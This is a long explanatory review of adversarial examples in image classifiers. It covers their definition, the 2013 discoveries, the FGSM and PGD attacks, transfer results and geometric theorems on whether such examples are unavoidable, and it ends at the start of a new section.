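# Adversarial examples: are they a fundamental weakness of deep networks, and have defences made progress?

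## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns images. For example, a neural network (a program built from layers of simple arithmetic units, with connection strengths, or weights, learned from labelled examples) correctly labels a photograph as a panda. An attacker then changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see, and the network gives the altered photograph a different label, often with high confidence.

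Adversarial examples in deep networks (networks with many layers) became known in 2013, and researchers still dispute their cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found "no consensus on the fundamental mechanism" after nearly a decade of work. Researchers also disagree about whether the many published defences have achieved much. Some of this disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things, so the terms need careful definition.

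### Definitions

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of all its pixel values) and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Let y be the true label of x. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is the perturbation, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

For an adversarial example, the model's label must be wrong, and the size of the perturbation, ‖δ‖, must not exceed a limit ε. Without the limit, an attacker could simply paste in a picture of something else. ε is meant to be small enough that no perturbation within the limit changes the true label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label the attacker chose beforehand.

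There are several ways to measure the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses the customary values for the limit, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, ε is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is 4/255 for ℓ∞. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value move by up to 8 of the usual 255 brightness steps.

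Each limit allows changes that the other forbids. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker may change a single value by half its range and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

The limit is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights. A black-box attacker lacks this full knowledge but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers, or may build a substitute model and attack that instead. White-box testing has become the norm, partly because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if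 the enemy knows how it works. Another reason, given in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), is that full knowledge permits the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measurement.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the percentage that it still labels correctly under attack, which ideally means under every perturbation within the limit. Computing that exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, meaning extremely difficult computationally, even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore run the best attacks they have and count the inputs that are still labelled correctly. If a classifier labels 9,500 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack finds working perturbations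 for 4,000 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 55%. The true figure cannot be higher and may well be lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining 5,500.

Searching for the worst case is useful even when nobody is attacking, because random testing can miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, but a deliberate search might find it at once.

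### The discoveries of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image x, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce that label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within the valid range. This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they solved an easier one, minimising c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l). The loss falls as the network comes closer to giving label l, and c sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. They ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, with different values of c to find a perturbation that made the network give the wrong label.

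The method worked on every image they tried, for all the networks they studied. One was AlexNet, whose success on ImageNet in 2012 had drawn wide attention to deep learning. They published a random selection of altered photographs, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two brightness steps out of 255, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

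Their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, compared adversarial perturbations with random noise. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. The 0% is unsurprising, because the search continues until the label is wrong. The small size of the perturbations matters more, since random noise about sixteen times larger caused only about half as many errors.

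Szegedy and colleagues also reported transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model fools another. Later arguments have relied heavily on this result. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for instance, takes it as a sign that the vulnerability is a systematic property of modern deep learning rather than an isolated implementation fault.

One experiment swapped adversarial digits among six models trained on the same data to see whether digits made to fool one model would also fool another. Some of the high error rates were not caused by the alterations. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 100 units produced 21.1% errors in a heavily constrained linear classifier, but that classifier already got 21.2% of the unaltered digits wrong. Other results did show transfer. Digits altered for a network with layers of 200 units produced 20.3% errors in the 100-unit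 network, which made no errors on the unaltered digits.

A harder test used networks trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which differ in size, on one half, and network C, which has the same design as A, on the other. They then altered test images to fool each network and showed the altered images to all three. Each network misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. The table gives the error rates on the altered ones.

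| Change to the test images | Errors of A | Errors of B | Errors of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A (size 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (size 0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (size 0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise (size 0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
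| Random noise (size 0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer between the halves was weak at the smallest perturbation size that fooled the original network. Error rates were 5% to 8%, two to four times those under random noise of similar size. This is unsurprising, because a minimal perturbation only just crosses the boundary between two labels in one network, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. Enlarging the same perturbations to 0.1 raised the error rates to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still produced under 3%. Networks trained with no images in common therefore share some of their weak directions, but fewer than networks trained on the same half, where the enlarged perturbations produced error rates of 96% and 98%.

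In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues made an early attempt to bound the problem mathematically. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed an upper limit on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The eight limits run from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of about 800,000 for the whole network. The researchers pointed out that a limit this large does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out.

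Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) had reached much the same result while working in computer security. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, they studied how easily a criminal could get a malicious file past a learned detector. Their attack lowers the detector's "malicious" score by gradient descent, taking repeated small steps in the direction that reduces the score fastest. If a step goes beyond the permitted distance from the original file, the attack moves back to the edge of the permitted region. This procedure is the core of the method now in standard use.

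Biggio and colleagues tested a gradient-descent attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add content but can hardly remove any without corrupting the file. Adding between five and ten keywords was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector could train a substitute on only 100 sample files, attack that, and do almost as well. Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant, because their score is almost flat far from the decision boundary and gradient descent had no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack could make progress and the networks' apparent advantage shrank. Many designers of defences later mistook the effect of such flat gradients for robustness.

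Attacks on learned classifiers are older still. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, begins with work from 2004 on spam filters, which spammers could defeat by changing a few well-chosen words. It describes the two papers of 2013 as a parallel discovery with different motives. Szegedy's group was trying to see what networks had learned. They expected the smallest label-changing edit to alter the object or its background visibly, and were surprised that the change was nearly invisible. The security researchers never cared much about invisibility. They assumed an attacker would naturally make every permitted change to get the most confident wrong answer, and Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal.

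### Why small changes add up

A perturbation can be tiny in every pixel and still change a linear classifier's answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general argument. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products to get a score, and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is above or below zero. Adding a perturbation δ to the input therefore changes the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ.

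Take a CIFAR-10 picture with its 3,072 values, let every weight be either +0.02 or −0.02, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who knows the weights moves each value by the full 0.031, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Every product then has the same sign, and the score moves by

3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 1.9.

Now choose the direction of each change by tossing a coin. The individual changes are exactly as large as before, but most of them cancel. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

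√3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031 ≈ 0.035.

If the score starts at +1 and the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the standard logistic function, the correct label starts with a probability of 73%. The random perturbation leaves it at about 72%. The aligned perturbation, with its signs reversed to lower the score, reduces it to about 28%, and the label flips.

The aligned perturbation is about 55 times as effective, a ratio equal to the square root of 3,072. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the ratio would be nearly 390. This explains why visible noise can leave a classifier's output unchanged while an invisible perturbation makes it misclassify the image. Deep networks are not linear, but they can behave almost linearly over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues took this near-linearity to be the main cause of adversarial examples, a claim that is part of the dispute over how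 networks are built and trained.

### From one step to many

In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the role that the weights play in the linear case. For each pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. An attack uses this gradient to adjust the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed.

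The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss for the true label.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel value. This costs one backward pass through the network.
3. Keep only the sign of each number, plus or minus.
4. Move each pixel value by ε in the direction of its sign, and cut off anything outside the valid range.

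In symbols, the perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss). For a two-class linear model, this is the worst perturbation possible under the ℓ∞ limit. With a large ε of 0.25, it raised the error rate of a linear classifier that tells threes from sevens from 1.6% to 99%. At the same limit, a stronger neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

For a deep network one long step can miss, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step is

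xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss)),

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has strayed outside the limit to the nearest permitted one.

If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and ε = 8, it must stay between 92 and 108. PGD begins at a random point in that range, say 103, and moves in steps of α = 2. If the gradient is positive for three steps in a row, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection brings back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because the other pixels have changed too, the value starts to fall. PGD updates all 3,072 values at once. The attacker can repeat the procedure from several random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

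A defence's measured accuracy depends on the number of steps in the attack and on the attacker's knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%. With the same perturbation limit each time, accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps, and 45.8% with twenty steps. When the seven-step examples came from a separately trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%. When they came from a copy with ordinary training, it was 86.0%, close to the accuracy on clean images.

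To check whether a better search could find much worse perturbations, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, which is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better on networks like these. This evidence does not extend to a defence that makes the gradients themselves useless, as the flat scores of the PDF detectors did. In that case, called gradient masking, the attack fails but other methods can still find adversarial examples.

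### What "fundamental" and "progress" can mean

People who call adversarial examples a fundamental weakness may be making any of three claims.

One is that the weakness affects every possible classifier, at least on certain kinds of data. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves theorems of this type, which are not specific to neural networks. If such a theorem applied to ordinary photographs at the usual limits, no new design or training method could avoid the weakness.

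A narrower claim is that the weakness belongs to networks as people now build and train them. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms", which better algorithms might repair. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) likewise concerns one family of networks, the kind long dominant in image recognition. Mądry and colleagues mention the suspicion that the weakness is inherent in deep learning, but conclude from their own results that secure networks "are within reach".

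The remaining claim is that adversarial examples show a network has not learned the human concept of a panda, however well it classifies ordinary pictures of pandas. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, and Carlini and colleagues see a fundamental difference between how people and machines make decisions.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false. If every classifier had the weakness, human vision would presumably have it too, and adversarial examples would be poor evidence that machines lack something people have. A network could also keep the same answer for all changes within 8/255 of each test image and still rely on patterns that no person would recognise as a panda.

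"Progress" is also ambiguous. It can mean a higher score on a fixed test, usually AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn: two versions of PGD that adjust their step sizes automatically, one attack that looks for the smallest sufficient perturbation, and one that uses no gradients. A fixed test allows fair comparison between defences. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, reports lower robust accuracy than the defences' own papers had given in all but one of 49 cases, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them.

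Progress can also mean security against an adaptive attack, one designed by an attacker who knows the defence. This is much harder to show, because a defence might resist all four parts of AutoAttack only because it happens to disrupt those methods. Croce and colleagues acknowledge this, and they invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks on the classifiers in their ranking. They exclude classifiers that have no usable gradients, use randomness to produce their answers, or run an optimisation before answering, since no standard test is reliable for these. A rising score is therefore decent evidence of security for the kinds of network the ranking admits, but weak evidence for other kinds.

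Researchers hold four competing views of adversarial examples. The first is that high-dimensional geometry makes them unavoidable. The second is that networks pick up real patterns in the data which people do not see, and which a tiny perturbation can reverse. The third blames the way networks are built and trained. Gorton and Lewis take this view, as do Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025). In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the latter group trace the weakness to networks storing more features than they have dimensions to hold them. The fourth is that tiny perturbations are the wrong test, because real attackers seldom have to keep their changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Supporters of the four views disagree about how to interpret the long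 record of broken defences, what adversarial training improves and what it makes worse, how far mathematical guarantees can extend, whether human vision has the same weakness, and whether larger models and other kinds of AI avoid it.

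## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes them unavoidable

Every practical classifier gets some region of its possible inputs wrong. People who hold this view argue that in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point lies close to that region, however small it is and whatever its shape. If they are right, better training could move the errors, but not far from ordinary inputs unless it removed nearly all of them.

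### Concentration of measure

The argument rests on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds at least half of the probability lies close to nearly every other point. The simplest example is a high-dimensional sphere.

Take the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. Now suppose a classifier errs on a cap around one pole that covers 1% of the sphere. A point's height above the equator is just one of its coordinates, and across the sphere these heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.018. The top 1% of a bell curve begins 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, so the cap begins at a height of

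2.33 × 0.018 ≈ 0.042.

A typical point has a height close to zero, so it is about 0.04 from the nearest error. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart; *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives the median distance as exactly √2. The nearest error is therefore more than thirty times closer than another random point.

On an ordinary globe, by contrast, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches only 11 degrees from the pole. The table gives the distance from a point on the equator to the edge of the cap.

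| Dimensions | Cap covers 1% | Cap covers one part in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.41 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 photograph) | 0.006 | 0.012 |

In 3,072 dimensions, cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance. Making the distance ten times larger would require an error rate below one in 10¹⁰⁰.

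The cap is also the best arrangement for the defender. The isoperimetric inequality implies that no other error region of the same size is further from typical points, and scattered errors are closer to them.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, a paper also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, applied this to classifiers. Their data lie on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if a model labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

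Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). The theorem assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the model makes some errors. It assumes nothing else about the model.

Their experiments show that a good test score can be misleading. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. PGD, restricted to moving along the sphere, still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. They also trained 60 networks of three different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the theorem allows.

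If photographs behaved like this, reducing the error rate would be the only defence. Adversarial examples would be hard to filter out, because most errors, including those no attacker made, would be close to a correctly classified input.

Under the theorem, a model can avoid adversarial examples only by making no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues found that a simpler network, which squares its internal values, learned a perfect boundary between the spheres when it had unlimited training data. With only a million training points, the same design made no errors on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method based on the distances between data points that is nearly perfect on this problem, even under attack, and needs only a modest amount of data.

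### Theorems for other kinds of data

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the sphere is one case among many. They measure how strongly a space is concentrated with a function α(b). If a set holds at least half of the probability and is widened by a distance b on every side, α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can remain outside it, over all such sets.

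Their proof is short. Suppose errors make up 1% of inputs, and choose b₁ so that α(b₁) is below 1%. Widening the error region by b₁ must then cover more than half of the space. If it did not, the points left outside would hold at least half of the probability, so widening that set of points by b₁ would cover more than 99% of the space and overlap with the errors. This is a contradiction, because every point in the set is more than b₁ away from any error. Widening the error region by a further b₂ then covers all but at most α(b₂) of the space, so an attacker who can move inputs by b₁ + b₂ can turn almost every input into an error.

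This theorem applies when the error rate is not negligible and the inputs come from a concentrated space. Such spaces include the sphere, the Gaussian distribution, and the uniform distribution on a cube. Any distribution with independent coordinates also qualifies, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. So does the set of rotations of a high-dimensional space, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses that kind of geometry to study networks with random weights. In these spaces, the perturbation needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√n when typical distances between points stay fixed.

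A proof that nearby errors exist does not give an attacker a way to find them. For some of these distributions, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find them in polynomial time, which computer scientists count as feasible.

Pixels in a photograph are not independent, however, and photographs do not fill a cube evenly. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption that looks more realistic. They suppose that a generator produces the images, as in AI image generation: it takes d random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, and turns them into a picture. They also assume that the generator is smooth, so that changing its input by a distance t changes the picture by at most L × t for some constant L. If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures whose label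 a perturbation of size η can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/2L²).

For η = 2L, this share is over 80%. If the pictures are scaled to have the same average length as the generator's inputs, about √d, a perturbation of 2L is relatively small when d is large and the generator is smooth. The same reasoning offers an explanation of transfer. If two classifiers agree on nearly all pictures, many perturbations must change both their answers.

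Shafahi and colleagues dropped the generator and allowed any distribution that is not too densely packed. Images are points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. For each class, U is the peak density of its images compared with an even spread over the whole cube, so U = 1 means a perfectly even spread. If the classifier gives that class's label to no more than half of the cube, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

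1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

With U = 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5, this comes to 93%. The ℓ∞ result is much weaker. At the usual limit of 8/255, the formula gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found sets that nearly match this weak bound, so a better proof could not improve it much in general. They did prove a stronger result for problems with very many classes.

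Unlike the other two, the theorems of Fawzi and of Shafahi concern how far an input must move before the classifier's label for it changes, so they apply even to a classifier that makes no errors.

### Errors in random noise

All four theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got around this by adding random noise to real photographs, shifting each pixel value by an independent draw from a bell curve. The noisy copies of any one photograph follow a known distribution, so the mathematics applies to them exactly.

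For a linear classifier, the distance d from the original photograph to the nearest error follows from the error rate on the noisy copies:

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and μ is the share of copies that the classifier gets wrong. If it gets 1% wrong at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions the noisy copies themselves are about 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5 away, more than twenty times as far. A small error rate under heavy noise therefore already implies an error very close to the photograph.

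Part of this result also holds for neural networks, which are not linear. For any classifier, the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most the value given by the same formula. This guarantee does not extend to the clean photograph, so Ford and colleagues measured that case. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they estimated the noise level at which 1% of copies are misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction.

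The prediction can also be wrong. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest error of this kind would be 0.246 away, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong label only 0.024 away, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, errors were further away than predicted. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues' network resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary one but did no better in noise.

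This is the best evidence for the geometric view, since it comes from real photographs and working networks. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 to be more than 0.5 from the nearest error, the network could misclassify at most about one copy in 3.5 million. Networks make far more errors than that. Ford and colleagues trained one on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

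The geometry does not explain why networks do so badly on noisy images. Ford and colleagues point out that people do much better on them. The result links poor performance in noise to adversarial examples, so this argument that adversarial examples are unavoidable would not apply to a classifier that handled noise well.

### Are photographs spread out enough?

Despite the name, distributions that show concentration of measure are spread out. The theorems may not apply to data that are concentrated in the everyday sense, packed into small parts of the input space.

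Shafahi and colleagues' formula is very sensitive to this. If the images of a class keep every pixel value within half of its range and are otherwise spread evenly, U rises to 2³⁰⁷², and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. Yet this is still a very loose description of a photograph. For comparison, a uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of 27.7, so a perturbation of size 18 could turn an image into a picture of something else.

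Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of pixels is not enough to cause the problem. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 length of each image, and they proved that it also doubles the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the image. A digit enlarged to 56 × 56 has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, yet CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to the variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class, which spreads the class over more of the space. They could not measure U for real photographs, and they considered it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength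 and how perturbations are measured. Still, they suspect that the limits for complex images "may be far worse than our intuition tells us".

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether anything like their sphere theorem could hold for MNIST. They defined an artificial error region by cutting off one end of the data along the direction in which the digits vary most. The region held 1% of the test digits, but the average digit was 6.59 away from it. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of about 5.0. On the sphere, a network already near the theorem's limit could not have a higher error rate and also have its errors farther away, so for real digits the error rate does not determine how close the errors have to be.

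The bound of Fawzi and colleagues is also far from what networks achieve. They trained an image generator that takes 100 random inputs on CIFAR-10 and estimated how smooth it was. Their bound implies that, for any classifier, at least a quarter of the images have some perturbation, no longer than a tenth of the image's length, that changes the label. For the mid-grey picture, a tenth would be about 2.8, more than five times the customary limit of 0.5. Perturbations of about 0.0002 of the image's length fooled undefended networks, and 0.002 was enough to fool an adversarially trained one, which is still 50 times below the bound. The bound may be loose, but as it stands it does not rule out a classifier that is robust at the usual limits.

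Pal and colleagues show in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) that a robust classifier can exist if each class is concentrated in a small part of the input space. Suppose, for example, that nearly all pictures of cats lie in one thin region and nearly all pictures of dogs in another, and that the regions are everywhere more than 2ε apart. A classifier can then label each input by whichever region is nearer. In any number of dimensions, no perturbation of size ε changes the label of these pictures, because a perturbed cat picture is still within ε of the cat region and more than ε from the dog region.

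Training may not find such a classifier, though. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argue that thin data regions are themselves a source of vulnerability because so many directions lead off them. A network can learn to classify points in the data region well and still be wrong just outside it, where it had no training examples. High dimension is part of this explanation, but the vulnerability comes from what the network learned, and other classifiers could avoid it.

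Human vision gives a further reason to doubt the assumptions. The theorems of Fawzi and of Shafahi apply to every classifier, including people. If no perturbation of a certain size changes what a person sees in a photograph, then photographs cannot satisfy assumptions that would make such perturbations unavoidable, as Fawzi and colleagues themselves conclude. Either small perturbations can fool people too, which experiments would have to settle, or natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs. With 100 inputs there is no conflict yet, because the bound still allows for a classifier that only large perturbations can fool.

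### A high dimension in the network

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also attribute adversarial examples to high dimension, but in the network rather than the data. The inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" differ from one another in almost every way possible, while photographs of cats differ in relatively few ways.

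They call the set of these inputs the network's perceptual manifold for the class. For CIFAR-10, it contains every input that the network assigns to the class with probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels by gradient steps until the probability passes 0.9.

To measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, they use the participation ratio. This takes the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and computes

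(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If they vary in three directions with variances of 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is 36/18 = 2, which is less than 3 because one direction has most of the variance.

| Images measured | Dimensions available | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
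| Manifold of an undefended CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Manifolds of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Manifold of an undefended ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| Manifold of CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

A second method, which estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, gave a smaller but still large gap on CIFAR-10, with about 20 dimensions for photographs and at least 500 for the undefended network.

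The model CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it has no fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues defined the manifold for a caption as all images that CLIP scores at least 0.6 for similarity to it. This threshold is demanding because real photographs score only about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat". Even so, the manifold filled nearly all of the space. A caption of random letters gave about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. The problem is therefore not confined to networks trained on a fixed set of labels.

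Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. If the "cat" region extends through almost all of image space, every picture of a dog is close to it. They illustrate the idea with a toy model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

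where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random pixel values. In each direction that the ellipsoid does not span, the image has to cover that difference. In the directions that it does span, there is nothing to cover unless the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that spans the whole space.

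The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the 8/255 limit allows perturbations no longer than 1.74. The model also predicts little benefit from going below 250 dimensions, since the first term at d = 250 is 470 out of a possible 512. Yet networks with participation ratios near 250 still misclassify more than a quarter of attacked images.

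The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench ranking. As Salvatore and colleagues predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional manifolds, and these manifolds were further from random images. The average squared distance rose from nearly zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce dimension. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern, as did results from a set of ImageNet networks. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the manifolds for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from them were recognisable as those animals. Samples from high-dimensional manifolds looked like noise.

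This correlation is some evidence for the theory, because the theory would have been refuted if the results had gone the other way. But the correlation does not show that high dimension causes the vulnerability. Adversarial training, the dominant way to make networks robust, might reduce the dimension and improve robustness through separate mechanisms. Robustness might also reduce the dimension, by making networks less likely to classify noise as a cat.

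Some of the correlation may come from how dimension and distance were measured. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network classifies noise as a cat after a few tiny changes, the samples are still mostly noise and their participation ratio will be high, so dimension and distance are not independent evidence. The 0.9 threshold is also stricter for robust networks, which typically assign only 60% to 70% probability to images they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for undefended networks. The comparison with people uses existing photographs, which are only a small part of what a person would confidently call a cat.

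One of the 18 networks fits the theory less well. Its robust accuracy is 43%, compared with 0% for an undefended network, but the participation ratios of its manifolds range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network can evidently become much more robust while some of its manifolds still fill nearly the whole space. Salvatore and colleagues did not directly test whether lower-dimensional manifolds make a network more robust. One could do this by training networks to have low-dimensional manifolds without showing them adversarial examples, and then attacking them.

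## The view that networks use real patterns people do not see

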